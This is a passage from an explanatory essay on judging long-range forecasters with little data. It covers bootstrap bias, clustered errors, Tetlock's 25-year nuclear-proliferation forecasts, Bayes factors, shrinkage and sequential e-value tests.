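The direction of the error depends on how the decades are related. Cogneau and Zakamouline (2013), in *Block bootstrap methods and the choice of stocks for the long run*, studied the common practice of resampling a short history of returns to estimate the risk of holding shares for a long time. They showed that block bootstrap estimates are generally biased. Improper use of the method usually understates the risk when returns are independent over time and overstates it when returns are mean-reverting, meaning good years tend to follow bad ones.

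Random joins probably explain the overstatement. In a mean-reverting history, recoveries tend to follow slumps, but a resample may join one slump to another. The same could happen with the record of a forecaster that tends to do better after a bad decade, perhaps because it learns from its mistakes. Five decades are too few to show whether A is such a forecaster, so an evaluator can't assume that the bootstrap is conservative.

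### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to studentise the bootstrap, which means computing a t-statistic for each resample instead of just an average. The evaluator subtracts A's actual average from the resample's average and divides by the resample's own standard error. The distribution of these t-statistics then provides the cutoffs, replacing those from the normal or t distribution. This works if the t-statistic behaves in the resamples much as it does in reality, which requires a fair number of blocks. Horowitz also warns that the usual formulas for test statistics need correction factors in resamples made by joining blocks, because the joins change the pattern of dependence.

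With A's five decades, studentising replaces an interval that is too narrow with an odd one, from −0.18 to 0.29, whose lower end is far below A's worst decade. Resamples that contain only the three best decades have little spread, so dividing by their standard errors produces huge t-statistics. Five of the 3,125 possible sequences repeat a single decade five times, so their standard error is zero.

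Another remedy is to calibrate the interval by widening it until its coverage is right. Zhai and colleagues correct for small numbers of blocks by replacing the normal cutoff with √(B/(B − 1)) times the t cutoff for B − 1 degrees of freedom, where B is the number of blocks. For five blocks, the new cutoff is 1.118 × 2.78, or 3.10. Multiplying it by the bootstrap standard error of 0.0555 gives 0.172, the same half-width as the t interval.

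In their simulations of two models of financial volatility, with 512 observations or about eight blocks, the correction lowered the false-alarm rates from 10.5% and 12.9% to 4.8% and 6.2%, against a target of 5%. But it assumes that the block averages are independent and roughly normal. Calibrating A's bootstrap this way therefore amounts to using the t-test, including the assumption that the bootstrap was supposed to avoid.

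A parametric model goes further and assumes a process that generated the scores. Horowitz describes several versions:

- An ARMA bootstrap assumes that each value is a fixed combination of past values and independent shocks. The evaluator estimates the combination, resamples the shocks and rebuilds the series.
- A sieve bootstrap assumes only that the process is linear, and uses more past values as the record gets longer.
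- A Markov bootstrap allows non-linear processes, but assumes that the next value depends only on the recent past.

Horowitz notes that the block bootstrap assumes less than any of these, and that its errors shrink more slowly as a result.

For A, a statistical model can help if the evaluator observes what happened within each decade. Suppose A's advantage in a decade is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed yearly contributions with equal variance, and the fifty yearly figures imply the same standard error of 0.062. The evaluator estimates the variance from fifty numbers instead of five, so the cutoff falls from 2.78 to 2.01. The interval becomes roughly 0.04 to 0.28, which excludes zero. But if the yearly contributions aren't independent, and a good year makes another good year more likely, the variance over ten years is more than ten times the yearly variance and the interval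 is too narrow.

Even the right model can't make the average more precise. Dzemski, Farago and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions*, analysed attempts to estimate 30-year share returns by resampling monthly ones. A history of 120 years has 1,440 months but only four separate 30-year periods. Logarithmic returns add up over time, so the average of the four 30-year returns equals 360 times the average monthly return, and the two methods give the same answer with the same error. More generally, Dzemski and colleagues prove that even the most efficient estimator using monthly data has the same small-sample problem as one using the 30-year returns directly.

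Their method gives valid confidence intervals when there are only a few long periods, but the intervals are very wide. They estimate the median real return on American shares over 30 years at 597%, with a 90% interval from 192% to 1,566%.

### Decades that the record does not contain

Every resample of A's record draws on the same five decades, so the bootstrap can't show how A would do in a different kind of decade. For example, if an economic collapse happens in one decade out of ten, and decades are independent, A's fifty-year record has a 59% chance of not including one.

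For example, Dzemski and colleagues estimated the 5th percentile of real 30-year returns on shares. It was a gain of 14% using American data alone, but a loss of 55% using pooled data from 21 countries. Someone who resampled only American history would think a 30-year loss very unlikely. The difference may be partly due to chance, since the 90% interval for the American figure ran from a loss of 57% to a gain of 204%.

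An evaluator can estimate how much a missing decade would matter because A's probabilities are on record. Suppose A always gave a collapse a 2% chance and the baseline gave it 9%. In a decade with a collapse, A's logarithmic score would be about 1.5 below the baseline's (ln(2/9) ≈ −1.5). If A averages 0.16 better than the baseline in other decades, its whole advantage disappears once collapses happen in about 10% of decades. Judging whether they are that common requires a longer history or other countries' records. A's five decades are only weak evidence, because the chance of seeing no collapse in fifty years is 59% if collapses happen in one decade in ten and 95% if they happen in one in a hundred.

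## Pool questions and forecasters from the same years

Resampling cannot add a sixth decade to forecaster A's record, but an evaluator can ask more questions about each of the five. If A had answered 100 questions per decade instead of one, the record would contain 500 score differences. This would help because luck that affects only one question tends to cancel out over a hundred. But a war or a recession can change the answers to dozens of questions about the same ten years, and asking more questions about those years does not cancel out this shared luck.

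### What 100 questions per decade are worth

Suppose a record has N score differences of equal variance, with m in each period. Any two from the same period have correlation r, and those from different periods are independent. By the formula used for overlapping windows, the m scores from one period are then worth m/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. Adding up the N/m periods gives

effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

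MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) call the denominator the Moulton factor in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists. With five decades, 100 questions per decade and r = 0.2, the factor is 20.8, so the 500 questions are worth about 24 independent ones. The table gives the effective number for other cases.

| Questions per decade | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
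| 10 | 34 | 18 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 84 | 24 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 25 | 10 |

The effective number of questions can't exceed the number of periods divided by r, however many questions the evaluator asks. At r = 0.5, for example, going from 10 questions per decade to 1,000 adds less than one effective question.

This limit follows from a simple model in which each score difference is the sum of A's true edge, a shock common to every question in the decade, and a shock that affects only that question. The correlation r is the common shock's share of the variance. Adding questions averages out the individual shocks, but the common shock stays in the average because it is in every score difference.

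As with overlapping windows, the size of r depends on how the forecasters disagree. If A expects faster growth than a rival in all 100 countries, a worldwide boom helps A on every question. If A expects faster growth in 50 countries and slower growth in the other 50, the boom helps A on half the questions and hurts A on the rest, so its effects largely cancel. A good set of questions therefore includes disagreements in both directions.

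Differences between two forecasters' scores can be correlated across countries. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, extended the Diebold–Mariano test to many countries at once. They compared OECD and International Monetary Fund growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016 (551 country-years) and found strong evidence of common shocks in the score differences, even though subtracting one institution's score from the other's removes some of the shared surprise. They found the same when comparing the Fund's inflation forecasts with a "no change" baseline for 127 countries. When such shocks are present, the variance of the cross-country average stays above zero no matter how many countries the evaluator adds.

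Common shocks also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 who has to answer many questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each event has a 90% chance under one winner and a 10% chance under the other, and the election is a coin toss. An honest forecaster says 50% to everything and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who forecasts as if one candidate is certain to win averages 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time, by a wide margin on 100 questions. The difference between their scores has a correlation of 0.64 across questions, so the 100 questions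 give about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than to make each one accurate. They recommend testing forecasters on several disjoint periods. Each period needs its own forecast date, because if only the resolution dates changed, the forecaster would face the same upcoming election every time. The gambler in the example would win five such periods in a row only about 3% of the time.

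Conditional forecasts can also remove some of the shared luck. In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast recalls that the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to war and instability if NATO dissolved. NATO grew instead, so the forecast did not fail. Likewise, a forecaster who gives separate probabilities for what would follow each outcome of the election can be right about its consequences without guessing the winner. The evaluator then scores only the probabilities whose condition came true.

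### Cluster the scores by period

Evaluators usually test a record like this by clustering. They group the scores so that scores in different groups are independent, and they assume nothing about the dependence within a group. With five decades of 100 questions each, the simplest version is the earlier t-test run on each decade's average score. It still has four degrees of freedom because it estimates the spread from five numbers. If the five numbers in A's table were averages of 100 questions each, A would still fall just short of the 2.78 cutoff.

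Asking more questions makes the decade averages vary less, so a given edge is easier to see. Suppose A's true edge is half the standard deviation of a single question's score difference, and that the shocks are normally distributed. Asking 100 questions per decade instead of one raises the test's power from 14% to about 46% if r is 0.2, and to 23% if r is 0.5. When r is 0.2, the average over all 500 questions is as precise as an average over 24 independent questions. A test on 24 independent questions would still have more power, about 65%, because the evaluator has only five decades from which to judge how precise the average over the 500 is.

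Ignoring the clusters is much worse than losing power. An evaluator who treated the 500 questions as independent when r was 0.2 would get a standard error 4.6 times too small, and a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 67%. Even at r = 0.01, the false-alarm rate is about 16% with 100 questions per decade and 55% with 1,000, so adding questions makes this mistake worse.

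Choosing clusters that are too narrow has a similar effect. A's 41 yearly forecast origins shouldn't be treated as 41 separate clusters, because their windows overlap. In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, clustering too finely produced far too many false alarms, and the problem grew as the sample got larger with the number of clusters fixed. Clustering too broadly reduced power and also raised the false-alarm rate somewhat, especially with few clusters. One rule of thumb they discuss is to use the clustering level that gives the largest standard error. For long-range forecasts, the clusters should be at least as long as the horizon.

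MacKinnon and colleagues also suggest leaving out one cluster at a time to see whether the result depends on it. A's average advantage of 0.16 falls to 0.125 without the first decade and rises to 0.21 without the fourth, so no single decade accounts for the whole advantage.

The cutoff of 2.78 still assumes that the decade averages are close to normally distributed, and adding questions can't guarantee this. Averaging 100 questions makes the sum of the individual shocks close to normal, whatever their distribution, but it doesn't change the distribution of the common shock. If most decades are quiet and a few are catastrophic, the decade averages will be far from normal, and five of them are too few to show it.

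### More forecasters add no outcomes

An evaluator can also enlarge a record by recruiting more forecasters, but only new targets add new outcomes. If 100 people give the same event an 80% chance, they all receive the same score, and the evaluator learns only what one forecast would have shown. Akgun and colleagues distinguish their own problem, in which two forecasters predict many countries, from an older one in which many forecasters predict a single economy.

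More forecasters help with claims about a group. When an evaluator compares experts with generalists, a small sample of experts may happen to be unusually good or careless, and a larger sample reduces that risk. But the comparison also depends on which events happened, and another hundred experts would face the same events. The scores are therefore dependent in two ways, because some come from the same person and others from the same period. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a two-way clustering method for such data. It adds the variance estimated by clustering on forecasters to the variance estimated by clustering on periods, then subtracts the part counted twice. It still needs a reasonable number of both forecasters and periods.

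### Expert forecasts made 25 years ahead

Tetlock's study of political experts also included a few long-range questions, and by 2022 enough time had passed to score them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Their study is one of the few with explicit probabilities, clear questions, a baseline and a 25-year horizon.

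In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Each round covered 21 candidates, including a single category for terrorist groups and other sub-national actors. In 1997 the forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions over the same three horizons. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. They left out countries such as Iceland because the answer was too obvious.

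Thirteen people took part in 1988, and four counted as nuclear experts because they said a good portion of their career had involved the subject. Of the 34 people in 1997, 11 counted as nuclear experts and nine as border experts because they had written on the topic. The others were the generalists. The table shows average Brier scores. The base-rate forecast assigns every candidate a probability equal to the share of events that happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

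| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Base-rate forecast | "No change" | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
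| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

To compare experts with generalists on nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues averaged each group's Brier scores for every candidate and horizon. The 42 questions at three horizons made 126 question-periods. In paired t-tests on these, the experts scored better than the generalists (t = 4.50) and the base-rate forecast (t = 2.44). On borders, the 40 questions made 120 question-periods. The experts did no better than the generalists (t = 0.82), but both groups beat the base-rate forecast.

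Averaging several people's probabilities usually made the forecasts more accurate, with the largest gain at 25 years. Adding forecasters can therefore improve a forecast, even though it adds no outcomes to the test.

### Recounting the 126 question-periods

The t-statistic of 4.50 is valid only if the 126 question-periods are independent, and they are far from independent. The horizons are nested, so a country that tests a weapon within five years counts as an event at 5, 10 and 25 years. The two rounds also asked about mostly the same countries. Ten of the 126 question-periods ended in an event, and all ten came from three countries.

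| Country | Tests that counted | Horizons with an event, 1988 round | Horizons with an event, 1997 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | May 1998 | 10 and 25 years | Not asked |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | 10 and 25 years | 5, 10 and 25 years |
| North Korea | 2006 | 25 years | 10 and 25 years |

Seven of the ten events come from tests by India and Pakistan in the same month, with Pakistan responding to India. The record therefore contains about two separate episodes of proliferation, one in South Asia and one in North Korea. If India and Pakistan had waited another eight months, their tests would have fallen outside the ten-year windows that opened in 1988.

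The two 25-year windows, 1988 to 2013 and 1997 to 2022, share 16 years. If chance events were spread evenly over time, the windows would have a correlation of 0.64 and give about as much information as 1.2 independent windows. Clustering by period leaves two clusters and one degree of freedom, for which the cutoff for t is 12.7. The border questions all date from 1997, so they form a single cluster and an evaluator can't compute the test. Finding no difference there is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help with borders. Nine border events happened within 25 years, but three involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia.

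A more generous recount clusters the forecasts by country. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, gives the average 25-year nuclear forecasts and their standard deviations for 11 countries separately and for the other 12 candidates together. An average Brier score is the squared gap between the average forecast and the outcome, plus the variance of the forecasts, so we can estimate it for each group from these figures. The experts' advantage over the generalists averages about 0.033 per candidate, and India, Pakistan and North Korea supply just over half of the total. A t-test on the 23 differences gives about 3.3 if the 12 pooled candidates all had the same difference, and a little less if they varied. The cutoff is 2.07, so the experts' advantage is still statistically significant.

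But a test on countries still treats 23 outcomes from one period of history as independent, and the shock they share can be large. Suppose India had kept to its policy of not declaring its weapons and Pakistan had followed. The experts had given the two countries average probabilities of 75% and 71%, against 54% and 51% from the generalists, so their confidence would have hurt their scores badly. The same calculation then puts their 25-year advantage at about zero. The experts' own forecasts implied roughly a one in four chance that India would not test.

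Tetlock and colleagues asked whether history could plausibly have gone differently for India, Pakistan and North Korea. In informal judgments made with colleagues in 2022, they did not consider a different outcome even moderately plausible for any of the three. They had the benefit of hindsight, and the generalists of 1988 and 1997 would probably have disagreed.

### What the experts could do

After the recount, the experts could still tell the countries apart. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Their forecasts above 50% were also wrong less often, in 15 of 66 cases compared with 37 of 83 for the generalists, so they were not simply predicting more events.

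In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. At 25 years, the nuclear experts scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. On border questions, the scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

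Even these figures can make the evidence look broader than it is. According to the reply, someone who acted whenever an expert's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But only one event in the study fell within a five-year window, Pakistan's tests after the 1997 forecasts. Eleven experts had forecast it, so the 82% corresponds to nine of them giving Pakistan a probability of at least 30%.

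Poast suggests why expertise might help with nuclear weapons and not with borders. Generalists may overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while border disputes require less technical knowledge to understand. The 25-year forecasts fit the first half of this explanation. Generalists gave Saudi Arabia 14% and Taiwan 7%, and experts gave them 6% and 1%. But with two topics and one history, we can't distinguish this explanation from chance. Tetlock and colleagues say their own result may be a "one-off fluke", since experts will occasionally win if researchers make enough comparisons.

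### Iran, and the authors' own doubts

Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their result depended on Iran, the close call they found most plausible. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022. The experts' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations of the score difference, because they had given an Iranian bomb a slightly higher probability than the generalists had (52% against 46%). When the researchers also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, the advantage fell to 0.36, and the t-statistic fell from 4.50 to 4.02.

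The check shows that the experts did not win merely because Iran stopped short of a bomb. It provides little evidence about dependence, because it changes a few outcomes and then runs the same test on 126 question-periods, which the test assumes are independent. It also shows that the result depends heavily on which country goes nuclear. On the 25-year forecasts, a Saudi bomb alone would reduce the experts' advantage by more than an Iranian bomb would increase it. The reply is more cautious than the original paper, stating that the experts' edge would vanish fast if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond".

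They also acknowledged other weaknesses in the study. The samples were small, the measures of expertise were crude, and the forecasters were rushed, spending about a minute on each country. The probability scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round it to zero, and 65% of all the answers were zero. The rounding had little effect on the Brier scores but a large effect on the logarithmic scores, for which the researchers replaced every zero with 1%. They described the questions as a deliberately biased sample from a narrow, calm slice of history.

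They worried most that history happens only once. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If a war had happened, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the generalists. Nobody can tell from a single quarter-century which group's estimate was closer to the true risk.

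The authors propose a follow-up tournament running from 2024 to 2049. Its 25-year window would not overlap either window in the original study, and its results would arrive 61 years after the first forecasts.

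## Express the record as odds

The t-test left forecaster A just short of significance, but someone choosing between A and the baseline needs to know how far the record should move their odds. The Bayes factor measures this. It is the probability one forecaster gave to everything that happened, divided by the probability the other gave to the same events. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder defend it as a measure of evidence and contrast it with significance tests, which support decisions such as rejecting a hypothesis.

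### From log scores to a Bayes factor

According to Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995), the odds after seeing the record equal the Bayes factor times the odds before. If A gave an outcome 60% and the baseline gave it 50%, the factor for that outcome is 1.2, and the factors for successive outcomes multiply. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them.

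A's five score differences against the baseline add up to 0.80, and e^0.80 is about 2.2.

| Disjoint window | Score difference | Factor for the decade | Bayes factor so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Years 11 to 20 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| Years 21 to 30 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.92 |
| Years 31 to 40 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| Years 41 to 50 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 2.23 |

Someone who began by thinking A's probabilities and the baseline's were equally likely to be right should now give A's a 69% chance. Someone who began by giving A's a 10% chance should move to about 20%. Kass and Raftery describe a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", 3 to 20 as positive evidence, 20 to 150 as strong, and anything higher as very strong. These labels are rough, and the standard depends on the use. Kass and Raftery cite an argument that forensic evidence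 alone should convict a defendant only if it makes the odds of guilt at least 1,000 to 1.

The t-test made the same five scores look more impressive because it estimates the role of luck from the spread of the scores A happened to get. Suppose the baseline gave a probability of 50% on the first question. To gain 0.30 when the event happened, A must have given it about 67%. If the event had not happened, A would have lost 0.43. None of the five scores is a loss that large, so their spread understates the risk A took. The Bayes factor accounts for that risk because it depends on the probabilities both forecasters stated.

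Only the logarithmic score converts into odds this way. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that adding up another proper score step by step can still identify the better model in a long enough record, under suitable conditions. But the total is not the logarithm of any odds, so total Brier scores can rank forecaster A above the baseline but do not give betting odds on A.

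### Each forecast must take earlier outcomes into account

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Dawid and Musio build their method on a chain of such probabilities, with each forecast conditional on everything that came before. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (2017) points out that the logarithmic score gives the same total whether one scores the whole history at once or one step at a time, but the Hyvärinen score, an alternative for continuous quantities, does not.

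A's disjoint windows meet the condition because the outcome of the first window is already known when A makes the second forecast, at the start of year 11. The decades don't have to be independent. A baseline that errs in the same direction for thirty years can invalidate a t-test, but the Bayes factor still correctly measures how much more probable the actual history was under A's forecasts than under the baseline's.

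Multiplying Bayes factors across overlapping windows can count the same evidence twice. Suppose A gives an event an 80% chance in the window that opens in year 1 and again in the window that opens in year 2, while the baseline gives it 50% both times. The event happens in both windows, so multiplying the factors gives 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. But the windows share nine years, so suppose both forecasters would have agreed that if the event happened in the first window, it had a 95% chance of happening in the second. A then gave the pair of outcomes a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 and the baseline gave it 0.5 × 0.95, so the Bayes factor is still 1.6 and the second forecast adds no evidence.

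The error grows quickly with the number of windows. If all 41 of A's windows had the same average score difference of 0.16, the sum would correspond to a Bayes factor of about 700, which is very strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. With 481 monthly windows and the same average, the Bayes factor would have 34 digits.

In principle, A could account for the overlap by stating conditional probabilities. In year 2, A would give one probability if the first window's event happens and another if it doesn't. By year 10, nine earlier windows are still open, so A would need 512 probabilities for a single question, one for each combination of their outcomes. Scoring disjoint windows is far easier.

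### How slowly the odds move

Suppose that windows come true 70% of the time, that one forecaster always says 70%, and that a rival always says 50%. Each window that comes true multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The average gain in logarithmic score is

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

per window. A Bayes factor of 20 requires a total gain of ln 20, or 3.0, so it takes about 36 independent windows. For ten-year forecasts, that is 360 years. Even then the better forecaster falls short of 20 slightly more than half the time, because 36 is the number at which the average gain reaches the target.

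The number of windows depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are.

| Better forecaster, who is right | Rival | Average gain per window | Windows for a Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.368 | 8 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.339 | 9 |
| 70% | 50% | 0.082 | 36 |
| 70% | 60% | 0.022 | 139 |

Even a perfect record doesn't help much. If the forecasts for all five decades come true, the odds in favor of the forecaster who says 70% over the one who says 50% are 1.4⁵, or 5.4 to 1. With four out of five the odds are 2.3 to 1, and with three out of five they are about even. Reaching 20 to 1 takes at least nine successes in a row, or ninety years.

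The Bayes factor also compares only the two forecasters. If windows come true 60% of the time, forecasters who say 70% and 50% are about equally wrong, so even a long record may not clearly favor either one. Kass and Raftery consider it an advantage that we can read the Bayes factor as a measure of relative success in prediction without believing that either side is exactly right.

### Forecasts of a single date

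Some of the most important long-range questions ask when something will first happen. Forecasters may publish a new predicted arrival date for human-level AI every January, but the same event resolves all of these forecasts.

Two hypothetical forecasters each assume a constant yearly hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened yet. The early forecaster has a median of 10 years, which means a hazard of 6.7%, and the late forecaster has a median of 40 years, which means a hazard of 1.7%. If ten years pass without the event, the early forecaster gave that a 50% chance and the late forecaster gave it 84%, so the Bayes factor is 0.84/0.50, or about 1.7, in favour of the late forecaster. If the event happens in year ten, the early forecaster gave that year 3.6% and the late forecaster gave it 1.5%, so the Bayes factor is about 2.4 in favour of the early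 forecaster.

| What happens | Bayes factor | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in year 1 | 3.9 | Early forecaster |
| Arrival in year 10 | 2.4 | Early forecaster |
| Arrival in year 27 | 1.0 | Neither |
| No arrival in 10 years | 1.7 | Late forecaster |
| No arrival in 20 years | 2.8 | Late forecaster |
| No arrival in 40 years | 8 | Late forecaster |
| No arrival in 58 years | 20 | Late forecaster |

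No arrival date can give odds of more than 3.9 to 1 in favour of the early forecaster. The odds can strongly favour the late forecaster, but only after a 58-year wait.

Scoring each January's forecast separately gives badly wrong odds. Suppose both forecasters keep their hazard rates fixed, so that every January the early one gives a 50% chance of arrival within ten years and the late one gives 16%. If the event arrives in year 20, the first ten forecast windows close without it and the next ten contain it. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all twenty forecasts favours the early forecaster by about 520 to 1, but the correct ratio is 1.5 to 1.

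An evaluator can validly use the yearly forecasts by scoring each one only on the following year. Every January, both forecasters state the chance of arrival in the next twelve months, given that it hasn't happened yet, and these probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole record. The method also lets forecasters change their minds. However, it tests only one-year forecasts, while the claim of interest is about decades. Someone who says every January that arrival is certain to come in 8 to 12 years gives the next year zero probability. After forty years without the event, that person has a perfect score on the one-year questions but has been wrong about every 8-to-12-year window that has closed. To judge long-range skill, the evaluator should choose one date and score the whole distribution each forecaster stated then.

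A median alone is not enough to calculate these odds. Another forecaster with a median of 10 years might spread 80% of the probability evenly over years 8 to 12, and put 10% before and 10% after. If the event arrives in year 10, this forecaster beats the late one by a factor of about 11, compared with 2.4 for the forecaster with a constant hazard. If nothing has happened by the end of year 12, the late forecaster leads by a factor of about 8. The odds move faster for or against a narrow forecast, so an evaluator needs the whole distribution, or at least several points on it.

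### Shrink the estimated edge

The Bayes factor compares two sets of stated probabilities. An evaluator may also want to estimate A's true edge, the average score difference A would show over a very long record. The obvious estimate, 0.16, is probably too high. If large edges are rare, a forecaster who shows one over five decades is more likely to have a small edge and some good luck than a large edge.

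Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling the estimate towards what the evaluator would expect of a forecaster before seeing any scores. Suppose true edges across forecasters are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. About two-thirds of forecasters then give the actual outcomes between 5% less and 5% more probability than the baseline does. The estimate keeps a share of its value equal to

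prior variance / (prior variance + standard error²)

For A this is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.062²), or 0.39, so the edge of 0.16 shrinks to about 0.06. A 95% range for the true edge is −0.01 to 0.14.

The answer moves a great deal with the prior.

| Prior standard deviation of skill | Estimated edge | Chance that A is better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 99% |
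| 0.20 | 0.15 | 99% |

These percentages are somewhat too confident, because the formula treats the standard error as known, and five decades give only a rough estimate of it. A's estimated edge also depends on the centre of the prior. If forecasters with A's background usually do worse than the baseline by 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.03.

The objection is that the result then depends mostly on the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, A's fifty years of forecasts get 39% of the weight and the evaluator's opinion gets 61%. A sceptic and an enthusiast can report edges of 0.02 and 0.15 from the same record. Kass and Raftery discuss a similar difficulty with Bayes factors, which need priors when a model has unknown parameters. They consider this need both good and bad, because priors bring in outside information but are hard to set when there isn't any.

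The prior has influence because the record is short, and omitting the prior wouldn't add data. Reporting the plain 0.16 is equivalent to using an infinitely wide prior, which treats an edge of 0.7, or twice the baseline's probability on every outcome, as just as plausible as an edge of 0.05. Hardly anyone believes the two are equally plausible. The prior's influence fades with more data. If A kept the same average and spread for fifty decades, the standard error would be 0.020, and even the prior of 0.05 would shrink the estimate only to 0.14.

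An evaluator with many records can also estimate the prior instead of guessing it. Suppose the average edges of fifty forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.08, while luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.062. Variances subtract, so the standard deviation of true skill is √(0.08² − 0.062²), or about 0.05. This works best if the forecasters' records come from different periods, because luck shared by the whole group can't be told apart from skill they share. Fitting the prior to everyone on a list also corrects for picking out the best record on it.

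Without such a list, the evaluator should publish the whole table and let readers find the row that matches their own view. A's record supports "probably better than the baseline" in every row, but "much better" only in the bottom two.

### Bets against the baseline

An evaluator of a long-range forecaster will want to test the record again each time a window closes, but with ordinary tests, this repetition raises the false-alarm rate. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters. A t-test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% gave false alarms 12% of the time when the evaluator also tested after 150, 300 and 450 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result.

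They propose e-values instead. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. One can think of it as the money held by an evaluator who starts with 1 dollar and, before each outcome, bets against the hypothesis that the baseline is at least as good as A. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against it. The chance that the fortune ever reaches 20 dollars under a true hypothesis is at most 5%, no matter how often the evaluator looks or when they stop.

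The scoring rule sets the terms of each bet. Suppose the baseline gives 50% and A gives 70%. Under the Brier score, the baseline does at least as well on average whenever the true chance is at or below 60%, the midpoint of the two forecasts, so a fair bet breaks even at 60%. If the evaluator bets as though A's 70% were exactly right, the bet multiplies the money by 0.7/0.6, or 1.17, when the event happens and by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, when it doesn't. At a true chance of 60%, these multipliers average exactly 1. Under the logarithmic score the break-even point is 60.3%, so the bet is almost the same.

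The evaluator can also choose a smaller stake. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, the true probability often lay between the two forecasts, and more cautious bets detected the challenger's advantage more often than bets that assumed its forecast was exactly right. In their case study, they bet on a probability three-quarters of the way from the first forecast to the challenger's. Here that would be 65%, with multipliers of 1.08 and 0.88.

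The Bayes factor is also an e-value, but it tests a stronger hypothesis, that the baseline is at least as good as A under every proper score. This hypothesis is false as soon as the true chance exceeds 50%, so evidence against it builds up faster. If A's 70% is right, the Bayes factor's multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 are the best bet against this hypothesis. A's Bayes factor of 2.2 gives a valid but cautious p-value of 1/2.2, or about 0.45.

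Much of the gap between 0.45 and the t-test's 0.06 arises because Henzi and Ziegel's method makes so few assumptions. It does not require a normal distribution, a stable variance or an estimate of the long-run variance, but it detects real differences less often than a t-test whose assumptions hold.

Their hypothesis is also strict, because it requires the baseline to be at least as good at every forecast. Rejecting it shows only that A was better at some point. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) tests whether one forecaster is better on average, which is closer to what a user of forecasts wants to know. It also provides a confidence interval for the average score difference that stays valid however often one checks it. Choe and Ramdas used the interval to compare forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds over 25,165 American baseball games.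 The betting odds were better on average, and the interval showed this from about the 10,000th game.

### Interleaved series for overlapping windows

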